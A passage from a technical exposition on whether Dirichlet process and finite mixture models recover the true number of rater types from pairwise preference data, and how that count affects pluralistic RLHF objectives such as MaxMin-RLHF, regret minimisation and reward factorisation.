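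The theorem covers binary choices. If every rater judges the same m pairs, each of the 2ᵐ possible patterns of choices has positive probability under G₀, because the logistic function never reaches 0 or 1. The second condition then holds regardless of how the choices were produced. It also holds when raters judge different pairs if the features are bounded, since no set of m choices can then have a marginal likelihood close to zero. A fixed number of comparisons can identify only a limited number of types. No method could be consistent above that limit, but the Dirichlet process mixture is inconsistent below it too.

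The theorem does not specify how far below 1 the probability stays. With three true types, five comparisons of the same two answers by each rater, α = 1 and a G₀ that makes every choice probability equally likely, the bound in the proof is 98.6%, and a posterior probability that high would satisfy an analyst.

Miller and Harrison do not regard inconsistency as a defect of the Dirichlet process, because the model assumes infinitely many types and so is misspecified for a population with only three.

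### What a prior on α changes

Miller and Harrison conjectured that inconsistency could persist when α has a prior. Ascolani and colleagues show that in some models it does not. They compare the posterior probability of s clusters with that of the true number t, and split the ratio in two:

P(K = s | data) / P(K = t | data) = C × R.

With π(α) as the prior density, the factors are

C = ∫ α^s π(α) / [α(α + 1) ⋯ (α + n − 1)] dα ÷ ∫ α^t π(α) / [α(α + 1) ⋯ (α + n − 1)] dα

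R = (sum of ∏ₖ (nₖ − 1)! Mₖ over groupings with s clusters) ÷ (the same sum over groupings with t clusters).

Only C involves α. When α is fixed, C equals α^(s−t) for every panel size. Miller and Harrison's argument shows that R does not shrink to zero when s = t + 1, so the ratio does not either.

When α has a prior, C shrinks as the number of raters n grows. For one extra cluster, C is the posterior mean of α given t clusters, and it falls in proportion to 1/log n. For j extra clusters, it falls in proportion to 1/(log n)^j. The decline is very slow. With one true type, one extra cluster and an exponential prior on α with mean 1, C is 0.12 for 1,000 raters and 0.066 for a million.

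To prove consistency, Ascolani and colleagues must also show that R does not grow fast enough to cancel this decline. Their main theorem requires the following:

- Each component produces values only within an interval of fixed width, as a uniform or truncated normal distribution does.
- The components are completely separated, so their intervals don't overlap.
- The prior on α has a density that behaves like a power of α near zero, and its upper tail falls off fast enough.
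- The model for each component is exactly right.

The tail condition can be hard to meet. In a worked example with a single uniform component, a Gamma prior meets it only if its rate is at least 38. The common Gamma(2, 4) prior has a rate of 4, and raising the rate to 38 would reduce its mean from 0.5 to 0.05. A uniform prior on a bounded interval always meets the condition.

Ascolani and colleagues also prove that the posterior probability of too few clusters tends to zero as the sample grows, both for these bounded components and for normal ones. In those models, then, the number of types inferred from a large sample can be wrong only by being too high.

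### What is unproved for Bradley–Terry raters

The consistency theorems do not cover Bradley–Terry raters. Complete separation would require that raters of different types could never make the same choices, but under the logistic rule every type can produce every pattern of choices. Ascolani and colleagues say that R needs a separate analysis for each kind of component. Their 2022 results do not settle whether a prior on α makes the inferred number of types consistent for raters, even when there is only one type.

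A rough calculation suggests that the inferred number does not approach the true one. If there is one true type, splitting off k raters into a second cluster contributes about 1/k to R, as before. This holds for k up to roughly √n, because a smaller group changes the panel's overall pattern of choices by less than sampling error. Summing 1/k up to √n gives about ½ log n. For a Gamma prior with shape a, C is about a/log n, so C × R stays near or above a/2 instead of vanishing. With an exponential prior (a = 1), the probability of a single cluster would remain below about two thirds.

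This problem does not arise with bounded components. Most component positions that G₀ allows would sometimes produce values outside the true interval, but the data contain no such values. Larger groups therefore contribute much less than 1/k, and R stays bounded.

This argument is a sketch, not a proof, and it describes enormous panels. A panel of ordinary size will contain few of the patterns that would justify extra clusters, because those patterns are very rare when each rater makes many comparisons.

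### A prior on the number of types

Nobile proved in 1994 that a finite mixture with its own prior on the number of components is consistent under much weaker conditions. The model for each type must be correct, the data must identify the types, and the prior must give every number of types a positive probability.

The proof rests on Doob's theorem, under which a posterior converges to the truth for all parameter values except a set with prior probability zero. For three types, the parameters are three reward functions and three shares, and the exceptions have zero volume in that space. The Dirichlet process prior gives probability zero to the set of all finite mixtures, so every population with finitely many types could be an exception, and the theorem does not guarantee convergence for any of them.

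Miller and Harrison show how the finite mixture discourages tiny clusters. As described earlier, a new rater joins cluster k in this model with weight nₖ + γ, where γ is the Dirichlet parameter. If n − 1 raters already occupy t clusters, and p(L) is the prior probability of L components, the weight of a new cluster is γVₙ(t + 1)/Vₙ(t), with

Vₙ(t) = Σ_L p(L) × L(L − 1) ⋯ (L − t + 1) / [γL(γL + 1) ⋯ (γL + n − 1)].

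This weight falls in proportion to n^(−γ), whereas in a Dirichlet process it stays at α. For example, let γ = 1 and let the prior probability of k + 1 components be 0.9 times that of k. The prior odds of exactly one rater being alone and the rest sharing a cluster, against all raters sharing one cluster, are then about 1.8/n. With 1,000 raters, these odds are about 0.0018, compared with about 1 for a Dirichlet process with α = 1.

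An analyst can compute the values of Vₙ in advance and use the same samplers as before. But the low probability of tiny clusters makes it harder for a sampler to build a new cluster one rater at a time, so Miller and Harrison recommend adding split–merge moves. The low probability also makes the model less likely to detect real types with only one or two members in the panel.

### Merging and truncating clusters

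Another option is to keep the Dirichlet process and adjust its output, most simply by ignoring clusters below some size, such as 1% of raters. Miller and Harrison note that this might give a consistent estimate, but they leave the question open. They also object that doing this abandons the model, and it is unclear which model would justify the rule.

Guha, Ho and Nguyen prove that their Merge-Truncate-Merge algorithm recovers the true number of types as the sample grows. For each posterior sample, the algorithm merges components whose parameters are very close, removes those with too little weight, and merges what it removed into the nearest remaining component. The thresholds shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than the error in the estimated population of types, so in large samples surplus components fall below the thresholds and real ones stay above them. *Bayesian mixture models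 (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to the Pitman–Yor process and to finite mixtures with more components than they need.

To set the thresholds, the analyst must know how fast the estimated population converges, and the parameters must lie in a bounded region. For finite mixtures with surplus components, Alamichel and colleagues use a rate of (log n/n)^(1/4), which is 0.29 for 1,000 raters and 0.06 for a million. For a Pitman–Yor mixture of normal distributions with a known scale, they prove a rate of 1/√(log n), which falls only from 0.38 to 0.27 over the same range. To put a Dirichlet process prior on Bradley–Terry raters, an analyst would need to derive a rate for that model and limit how strong a rater's preferences could be.

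The thresholds also contain a constant that no theorem determines. In Alamichel and colleagues' simulations with three true clusters, some value of the constant gave the right answer at every sample size. Smaller values left extra clusters, and some larger ones removed every cluster. They suggest trying many values to find a range over which the estimate stays the same, and collecting more data if there is no such range. On 190 measurements of a blood chemistry variable, the estimate stayed at two clusters over such a range in most versions of the model, which matched an earlier analysis.

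### How much it matters at realistic sample sizes

Alamichel and colleagues drew up to 20,000 points from three normal distributions, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and fitted a mixture with ten components. Each column of the table is for a different Dirichlet parameter for the weights, and each entry is the posterior mean number of clusters.

| Observations | Parameter 0.01 | Parameter 1 | Parameter 3 |
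|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 200 | 3.0 | 6.9 | 9.7 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 |

With ten components and a small parameter, this finite mixture behaves much like a Dirichlet process whose α is ten times the parameter. The choice of parameter matters far more than the sample size. With a parameter of 0.01, the estimate is right from 200 points onwards, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fail to concentrate.

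The middle column looks worse than it is. Rousseau and Mengersen proved in 2011 that, under certain conditions, the weights of surplus components shrink toward zero if the Dirichlet parameter is less than half the number of parameters per component. Each component here has five parameters, so the threshold is 2.5. With a Dirichlet parameter of 1, the surplus components' weights do shrink as the sample grows, but each of these components keeps a few members, so the count still rises to 8.7. With a Dirichlet parameter of 3, the surplus components can take over part of a real component's weight.

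Chaumeny and colleagues ran 50 simulations with four normal clusters, the smallest containing only 1% of the data, and gave α an exponential prior. With 500 points, the Dirichlet process mixture and the finite mixture gave similar results. With 10,000 points, the Dirichlet process mixture tended to give more clusters than there were, and in some datasets the most probable number of clusters was too high.

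Summarising the samples as a single grouping often corrected this error. At 10,000 points, the grouping that minimises variation of information, a distance based on how much knowing one grouping tells us about another, had four clusters in all 50 datasets. But with common search methods, minimising Binder's loss, the pair-counting distance described earlier, could greatly overestimate the number of clusters, even when the posterior was centred on the right number.

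All these simulations used normal distributions. Binary choices carry much less information per observation, so the sample sizes do not translate directly into numbers of raters.

### When the rater model is wrong

The theorems so far assume that the model describes exactly how members of a type choose. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, drop this assumption for the finite mixture with a prior on the number of components, which is consistent when the model is right. They show that if the components have even slightly the wrong shape, the posterior probability of every finite number of components tends to 0 as the data grow.

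The proof uses the fact that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on distributions very close to the true one. For any k, a mixture of at most k components of the wrong shape stays at least some fixed distance from the true distribution, so enough data will rule out any finite number of components.

Cai and colleagues fitted normal components to data from Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails than normal distributions. The inferred number of components kept rising as the sample grew from 50 to 10,000. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two normal ones. With gene data from mouse brain cells, the inferred number matched the accepted number of cell types at 100 cells, then rose above it as they added more. Limiting the number of components did not help. When the limit was six and the true number was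 two, the posterior concentrated on six.

In Chaumeny and colleagues' analysis of the same mouse data, the wrong component model inflated the number of clusters more than the Dirichlet process prior did. The accepted number of cell types is seven. When the components could represent correlations between genes, the most probable number was eight for both the finite mixture and the Dirichlet process mixture. When they could not, it was 16 and 18, respectively. The wrong component model therefore added at least eight clusters, while the Dirichlet process prior added at most two.

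Cai and colleagues conjecture that the inferred number of components also diverges for Dirichlet process mixtures. Their theorem does not apply directly to raters who each make a fixed number of comparisons. It requires every finite mixture to have a unique set of components, which fails when there are more types than the comparisons can identify. It also requires components with extreme parameters to become infinitely flat or infinitely concentrated, whereas raters of a type with an extreme reward gap make the same choice every time. For raters, the theorem is a reason for caution only by analogy, but the mechanism behind it is easy to reproduce.

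### Values that vary smoothly

Suppose there are no types, and the reward gap between detailed and short answers varies smoothly across the population, so that every probability of choosing the detailed answer, from 0 to 1, is equally common. If each rater makes four such comparisons, 20% of raters will choose the detailed answer 0 times, and another 20% each will choose it 1, 2, 3 and 4 times.

The best mixture of two types predicts 19%, 22%, 17%, 22% and 19%. These are so close to the true percentages that each rater supplies, on average, only about 0.005 nats of evidence against two types. With 500 raters the total is 2.7 nats, less than BIC's penalty of 6.2 for a third type, so an analyst who used BIC would report two types. With 10,000 raters from the same population, the evidence is 53 nats and the penalty is 9.2, so the analyst would report three.

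Three types reproduce the frequencies exactly, so adding raters would never require a fourth. But if each rater made 20 comparisons, an exact fit would take 11 types. The number of types the data can support therefore depends on how many comparisons the developer collected from each rater, not on how many kinds of people there are. Moreno and colleagues' approach, which lets members of a cluster vary around a common centre, suits this population better.

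### Fatigue and position bias

Fatigue can create smooth variation even when everyone has the same values. Suppose all raters prefer detailed answers with a reward gap of 2, and so choose them 88% of the time, until they tire and start choosing at random. A rater who tires halfway through chooses the detailed answer 69% of the time overall, which looks like a reward gap of 0.8. If raters tire at different points, their apparent gaps will range from 0 to 2, and a larger panel will again seem to contain more types.

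If all raters tire at the same point, no extra types appear, because their totals vary slightly less than the model predicts and adding types can only increase the predicted variation. So the model can be wrong without inflating K. Errors inflate K when they make raters differ from one another in ways the model represents as differences in values.

Position bias is a tendency to choose whichever response appears first. Suppose all raters prefer detailed answers by a reward gap of 2, but half also have position bias, which adds 2 to the reward of the first response. The biased raters choose the detailed answer 98% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. If the order is random, they choose it 74% of the time on average, compared with 88% for the other raters. A model that ignores order would fit two types, with reward gaps of about 1 and 2, although all the raters value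 detail equally.

The error is worse if one kind of answer usually comes first. When detailed answers always appear first, raters who are indifferent to length but have this bias choose them 88% of the time and seem to strongly prefer detail. The developer can correct both problems by randomising the order, recording it, and including it in the model with a separate weight for each rater that doesn't affect the clusters. The model can also let each rater's consistency decline over the session. These corrections only help with errors the developer has thought of.

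### Coarsened likelihoods

Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior is meant for errors that nobody has identified. An ordinary posterior conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. A coarsened posterior conditions on the model having produced data close to what was observed, which leaves room for small errors in the model. In a common approximation, the analyst raises the likelihood to the power

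a / (a + n),

where a is a positive number that the analyst chooses. The data then carry as much weight as an/(a + n) raters, which is always less than a. Small misfits can no longer build up into overwhelming evidence for more types.

With a = 500 and 10,000 raters from the smoothly varying population, the power is 0.048, which reduces the evidence against two types from 53 nats to 2.5. The reduced evidence would never exceed 2.7 nats, however many raters the developer recruited, so the analyst would keep reporting two types as the panel grew. According to Alamichel and colleagues, Miller and Dunson used this method to infer the number of components when fitting normal distributions to skewed data.

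Coarsening can hide a small minority of raters along with flaws in the model, because the minority may supply no more evidence per rater than a flaw does. The analyst has to choose the value of a by deciding how large a misfit to ignore, and cannot determine that from the raters' choices alone. The samplers described earlier also need an approximation, because each rater's likelihood is a sum over types, and a power of a sum does not separate into one term per type.

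### The count and the predictions

A Dirichlet process mixture can estimate the population accurately and still get the number of types wrong. Suppose every rater has a reward gap of 2 in favour of detailed answers. An estimate that gives 99.9% of the population a gap of 2 and 0.1% a gap of −2 has two types instead of one. But it predicts that raters choose the detailed answer 88.0% of the time, close to the true figure of 88.1%.

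Statisticians often measure such errors by the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which members of one population would have to change to match the other. Here it is 0.001 × 4, or 0.004. Nguyen proved in 2013 that, under certain conditions, the population estimated by a Dirichlet process mixture converges to the true one in this distance. The estimated number of types can stay wrong even as the distance shrinks, because extra types with tiny shares add almost nothing to it.

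In a simulation, Miller and Harrison drew between 50 and 1,000 points from three normal distributions and fitted a Dirichlet process mixture, with an exponential prior on α, and a finite mixture with a prior on the number of components. The two methods' estimates of the overall distribution were almost identical and improved at about the same rate. The finite mixture's posterior on the number of clusters concentrated on three, but the Dirichlet process mixture's did not, because its groupings kept including tiny extra clusters.

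The overall distribution can also converge when the component model is wrong, and in Cai and colleagues' theorem this convergence drives up the number of components. A wrong component model may affect the groupings less than the count. In Chaumeny and colleagues' mouse data, the most probable numbers of clusters were at least twice as high for models that could not represent correlations as for models that could, but the adjusted Rand index was similar, at 0.33 to 0.35 compared with 0.35 to 0.38. The extra clusters mostly subdivided larger ones.

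Good predictions do not even identify how rewards are distributed among raters unless each rater makes enough comparisons. In the smoothly varying example, a mixture of three types and a population with no types give exactly the same predictions for four comparisons per rater, and their predictions would first differ at a sixth.

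## What the number of types changes in training

A developer can use the inferred types to train one model for everyone, with an objective that combines the types' rewards, or to serve each type separately and match every user to a type. The number of types hardly matters if the objective is an average, but it can change which response the model learns to give if the objective prioritizes the worst-off type.

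### Three responses and a thousand raters

Suppose 1,000 raters belong to three types, with 900, 90 and 10 raters each, and the developer must choose among responses A, B and C. The rewards below are relative to the model's answer before training, which has reward 0 for everyone.

| Type | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 raters | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 90 raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 raters | −1 | −2 | 1 |

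The mixture may separate all three types, merge the 10 raters with the 90, or put everyone in one type. We treat a merged type's reward as the average of its members' rewards. A Bradley–Terry fit to their pooled choices would give slightly different numbers but the same decisions.

| Types found | Average reward (A, B, C) | Choice | Worst-off type's reward (A, B, C) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
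| One | 2.69, 1.96, 1.45 | A | 2.69, 1.96, 1.45 | A |
| Two (900 and 100) | 2.69, 1.96, 1.45 | A | −0.1, 1.6, 1.0 | B |
| Three | 2.69, 1.96, 1.45 | A | −1, −2, 1 | C |

The average is the same in every row because merging types does not change their members' total reward. Even a badly estimated small type has little influence on the average. Without the ten raters, A leads B by 0.72, so the ten would have to favour B by more than 72 to reverse the decision. An estimate that large is possible only with a poor base distribution, like the very wide one that gave a perfectly consistent rater a weight of 82.

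Under the worst-off rule, each extra type changes the choice. If the mixture model misses the smallest type, which has ten raters, the developer picks B, the response those raters like least. If the mixture model finds that type, the developer picks C, and the average reward falls from 1.96 to 1.45 to protect 1% of the raters. Having the trained model alternate between responses would not help, because any use of A or B would lower the ten raters' reward below 1.

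*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applied the worst-off rule to language models. At each training step, the algorithm finds the type with the lowest reward under the current model and updates the model to raise that type's reward. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

The rule needs a common zero for all types, which choices alone do not provide. Adding 5 to every reward of the 90 raters would leave their choice probabilities unchanged, but they would no longer be the worst-off type. If the model had found only their type and that of the 900 raters, this change would make the developer pick A instead of B. The example avoids this problem by measuring every reward from the same original answer.

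### A type made of careless raters

Now suppose the ten raters in the smallest type have no preferences and choose at random. Their true reward is 0 for every response, but the model has to estimate it. If each rater makes 20 comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of the three candidates and the original answer, each estimated reward has a standard error of about 0.24.

Without this spurious type, the worst-off rule picks B, which gives both real types a reward of 2. With it, the lowest reward for B or C is almost always the one estimated for the careless raters, which is noise. If the other types' rewards are known exactly, the rule picks B in 42% of cases, C in 42% and A in 17%, so ten careless raters would change the result more than half the time.

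Chidambaram and colleagues use a different worst-case objective, minimising the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is the expected reward it would get from a model trained only for it, minus its expected reward from the shared model. Any constant added to a type's rewards cancels in this difference, so the types' rewards do not need a common zero.

Using regret also works better when some raters are careless. These raters have almost no regret whichever response the developer picks, so the choice depends on the real types. The largest regret is 2 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C, so the developer picks B. If the ten raters instead have the real preferences in the first table, the largest regrets are 2, 3 and 1.5, so the developer picks C. In this example, minimising the largest regret protects a real minority without letting a spurious one change the choice. It would still fail if a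 spurious type appeared to have very strong preferences.

As another safeguard, the developer can use the posterior for K instead of fixing the number of types, by calculating the worst-off type's reward in each posterior sample and averaging the results. In the example with a real minority, if the samples contain either two or three types, B is better when the probability of three types is below one in six, and C is better when it is above. The developer cannot make this trade-off with a method that reports only one grouping.

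A developer could also maximise the average reward of the worst-off 10% of raters. This gives −0.1 for A, 1.6 for B and 1.0 for C, whether or not the model separates the ten raters from the 90. The developer would therefore choose B, even if the ten were careless. However, this objective gives weaker protection to a very small group with real objections.

### Matching a new user to a type

A system that serves the types differently must infer each new user's type. With α = 1, the prior probabilities for a new user of the example system are about 90% for the largest type, 9% and 1% for the other two, and 0.1% for a type not yet seen.

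Suppose the user repeatedly chooses between two responses like A and B, and only the type with 90 members prefers B. If the user picks B each time, the probability that they belong to that type rises from 9% to 24% after one choice, 51% after two and 77% after three. A few well-chosen questions can therefore identify a member of a fairly small type, if the types disagree clearly.

A user is more likely to belong to an unseen type when none of the known types predicts their choices well. All three known types prefer C to the original answer. If the base distribution makes every choice probability equally likely, a user who picks the original answer over C five times out of five has a 34% probability of belonging to no known type. After eight out of eight, the probability is 97%.

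If the probability is high, the system could give the user a response that every known type finds acceptable (C in the example), ask for more comparisons, or learn the user's preferences from that user's choices alone. The developer could also recruit more raters with views similar to the user's. A finite mixture provides no such warning and may assign the user to a poorly fitting type with high confidence.

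In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) built a similar system for a simulated tutor. Each student asks 24 questions and, for each one, chooses between two answers in different teaching styles. The system models earlier students with a mixture of normal distributions and uses that mixture as the prior for the next student.

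One very broad component represents students unlike any seen so far. With α = 20, its weight after n students is at least α/(α + n), the Dirichlet process's probability of a new cluster. This minimum falls from 71% after eight students to 5% after 350. The system adds a component when the broad one fits a student's choices better than any other component does. It estimates a single set of components with a procedure similar to EM and allows at most 16, so it is not a full Dirichlet process mixture.

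Puech and colleagues scored each method on a scale where 0 means showing random pairs of answers and 100 means always showing a student's two favourites. On three groups of new students, their system scored 44 to 48, the best competing method on each group scored 33 to 38, and a method that learned each student's preferences separately scored 27 to 30. A language model played all the students, so the test measures how well the system learns simulated preferences, not whether it would satisfy real students.

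A comparison with a fixed library of types shows why a system should allow for unseen types. When new students had the same eight profiles used in development, relying on the library worked about as well as the full system. When they had eight new profiles, relying on the library worked worse than learning each student separately.

Sharing information between users can also do harm. In a simulated population whose users had nothing in common, using the mixture for every user made results 13% worse than learning each user separately. The system avoids this by using the mixture only while it predicts earlier users' choices better than separate learning does.

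The system sometimes shows a student a less suitable pair of answers because the choice between them will help reveal the student's type. On the development students, this improved the results by only 0.5%, which could be chance.

### What replaces the concentration parameter

Other methods for language models also need a setting that limits how much diversity they can represent. For example, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) clusters raters and trains a reward model for each cluster. The table compares the settings.

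| Method | Setting in place of α | How it is chosen |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Number of types | Two, to match the simulated groups |
| EM version of direct preference optimisation (Chidambaram and colleagues) | Number of types | Four, using validation data |
| MiCRo (Shen and colleagues) | Number of reward heads, and a penalty for using them unevenly | By the developer, after trying several |
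| Clustering of raters (Shashidhar and colleagues) | Number of groups | Two, after inspecting learned rater vectors |
| Variational preference learning | Length of the user vector, and the strength of its prior | By the developer |
| Reward factorisation | Number of shared reward functions | By the developer |
| Variational reward factorisation (Lee and colleagues) | Number of shared reward functions, and a penalty that keeps them apart | By the developer |
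| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Number of reward functions in the ensemble | By the developer |

Unlike most of these settings, α does not fix the number of types, but when the data are weak, it can determine the inferred number almost as firmly as choosing K would.

### Results with a chosen number of types

Chakraborty and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single reward model can fail a minority of raters. In their MaxMin-RLHF experiments, they used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70% of the second group's choices. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted only 42%, which is worse than guessing.

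They then assigned each rater to whichever of two reward models fitted better, retrained the models and repeated. After four rounds, every rater was in the correct group. On one pair of groups, the model trained with the worst-off rule beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons judged by one group's preferences and 60% judged by the other's. With a single reward trained on equally sized groups, the figures were 56% and 52%.

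These results provide little evidence about small types. The raters whose types the algorithm recovered appear to have come from two equal groups of 30, and the developers knew the right number of types. Each win rate is also calculated from 50 prompts, so its standard error is about seven percentage points.

Chidambaram and colleagues adapted direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Their EM algorithm trains one language model per type and gives a rater's comparisons more weight in the models for that rater's more probable types. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of types, so each spurious type requires memory for another full model.

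They chose four types because the models' margins between preferred and rejected responses peaked there or rose only slightly beyond it. Accuracy showed no clear trend. Four matched the number of national populations in one of the two datasets, but the other dataset came from three simulated personalities. The validation data also included every true group, which a developer who doesn't know the groups cannot guarantee.

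Combining the four models to minimise worst-case regret reduced it from 3.18 under ordinary training to 1.73 on the national data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data. On the personality data, however, the calculation covered four inferred types although there were only three personalities. Low worst-case regret over inferred types does not guarantee fairness to the real groups, especially if the model has merged some of them.

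Shen and colleagues train several reward heads on a shared language model, and a small network called a router sets the weight of each head for each prompt. They then train the router further on 50 examples for each quality users might want, such as clarity or humour. On a test covering nine qualities, accuracy rose from 66% with a single reward to 82%. On a test covering five qualities, it rose only from 76% to 78%.

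Using too few heads reduced accuracy, while extra heads did little harm because the router gave them low weights. However, the router needed more labelled examples when there were more heads. Extra heads would do more harm under a worst-off objective, which does not account for how common a type is. The training penalty also pushes the router to use all heads equally, whereas a Dirichlet process typically produces a few large types and many small ones.

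Few of these experiments cluster real raters. Shashidhar and colleagues did so with 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model for all 21 predicted 52.1% of choices, and separate models for two groups predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. All three are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Shashidhar and colleagues don't report the pooled model's accuracy on each group, so the small gain could reflect one group being easier to predict.

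The evidence for groups in these data is also weak. When the model represented each rater with eight numbers, the most similar pair had a similarity of 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 random vectors of eight numbers, we would expect about one pair to be at least that similar. When the model used 16 numbers, different pairs were the most similar.

A similarity threshold can be as hard to set as the number of groups. Puech and colleagues tested COLDB, a method that separates users whose estimated preferences differ by more than a threshold. In a simulated population with two types, one setting produced two clusters on average after 80 choices per user, while another still had a single cluster after 160.

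### Results with continuous user vectors

Other methods, such as variational preference learning and reward factorisation, place each user at a point in a continuous space, so they have no types to count. In reward factorisation, the number of shared reward functions limits how many independent ways users can differ, but even two functions allow infinitely many different users.

Lee and colleagues tested both against their own variational form of reward factorisation, which represents a user as a distribution instead of a point. These are the accuracies on simulated users with very diverse preferences:

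| Method | Users seen in training | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Reward factorisation | 94.4% | 81.1% |
| Variational reward factorisation | 95.6% | 95.1% |

Personalisation can do worse than ignoring differences between users. Reward factorisation fitted familiar users well but lost 13 points on new ones, whose weights it had to estimate from a few choices. The variational form avoids this by matching each user to patterns learned from the whole population, much as a mixture model does. The benefit was much smaller on the real users in PRISM, less than three points above the single reward's 60.1%. Lee and colleagues ran all these tests themselves, so an independent comparison might be less favourable to their method.

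The penalty that keeps the shared functions distinct plays the role most similar to that of α, because without it several functions could represent the same preference. Removing the penalty reduced overall accuracy on the diverse users from 95.3% to 91.7%.

The variational form is also faster. It calculates a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds after the language model has processed the user's choices. Ordinary reward factorisation and two similar methods take 83 to 114 milliseconds because they run an optimisation for each user. A Dirichlet process mixture with linear reward heads could also match a new user to the fitted types quickly if it kept those types fixed, but updating them would require more sampling.

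Even with these methods, a developer who trains one model for everyone must decide whom to protect when combining millions of user vectors into an objective. Maximising the reward of the worst-off individual would not work, because that person would often be someone whose vector was badly estimated. The developer would have to average the vectors, protect some fraction of users, or group the vectors after all.

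### An ensemble without groups of raters

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* trains several reward functions so that their split on each pair of responses matches the raters' split. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, about 60% of the reward functions should too. This method doesn't divide raters into types or estimate a vector for each one. The paper reports that its training method improves the match.

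This approach works without rater identifiers, so it can use datasets unsuitable for a Dirichlet process mixture over raters. But the reward functions do not represent groups of people, because many different populations can produce the same splits. A worst-off objective applied to the ensemble would therefore improve the score from whichever reward function scores lowest, and there may be no group of raters who hold the values it encodes.

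### The case for discrete types

Discrete types make it possible to pool data across raters. If 90 raters of one type make 20 comparisons each, their shared reward function can be fitted to 1,800 comparisons instead of 20, which reduces the standard error by a factor of about 9.5. Pooling helps most when each rater gives little feedback, provided the raters within a type have similar values. In simulations by Puech and colleagues, learning from earlier users removed 76% to 85% of the avoidable loss when there were two types, but only 24% to 28% when preferences varied smoothly.

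Types are also easier to inspect than vectors. One of the heads trained by Shen and colleagues always picked the clearer response on the test pairs for clarity, but picked the more creative wording only 28% of the time. They propose testing each head on safety datasets and disabling any that favours harmful responses. With a Dirichlet process mixture over raters, a developer can also look at the people in each type. If ten raters form a type, the developer can check how quickly they answered, ask them the same questions again and read their explanations. This is the most direct way to tell a careless group from a real minority before a worst-off objective gives the group a veto.

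Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences probably lie on a continuous spectrum. They defend types as a standard approximation in psychometrics, economics and recommender systems, and argue that types make preferences easier to identify from limited data.

### The case against discrete types

Using types is inefficient when people differ in several independent ways. If raters can be for or against ten qualities, there are 1,024 possible combinations. A mixture needs a type for each combination that matters, whereas a continuous model needs only ten numbers per person. The tutoring study used 350 simulated students, each with a different combination of traits, who would be hard to describe with most methods that rely on groups of identical users.

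The same study gives direct evidence that counting types may be unnecessary. For the development students, allowing people to differ from the average mattered more than the number of groups. A single broad normal distribution worked as well as the mixture, even though these students had only eight distinct profiles. A single type with no variation between members increased the avoidable loss by 16%.

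When values vary smoothly, the boundaries between types are arbitrary, and people just either side of one may receive different models although they want nearly the same thing. Two people at opposite ends of the same type share a model that suits neither, so a fairness guarantee for types doesn't protect the individuals within them.

If a mixture's types allow variation between members, a developer can still inspect the groups, and a user's own choices can move the estimate away from the group's average.
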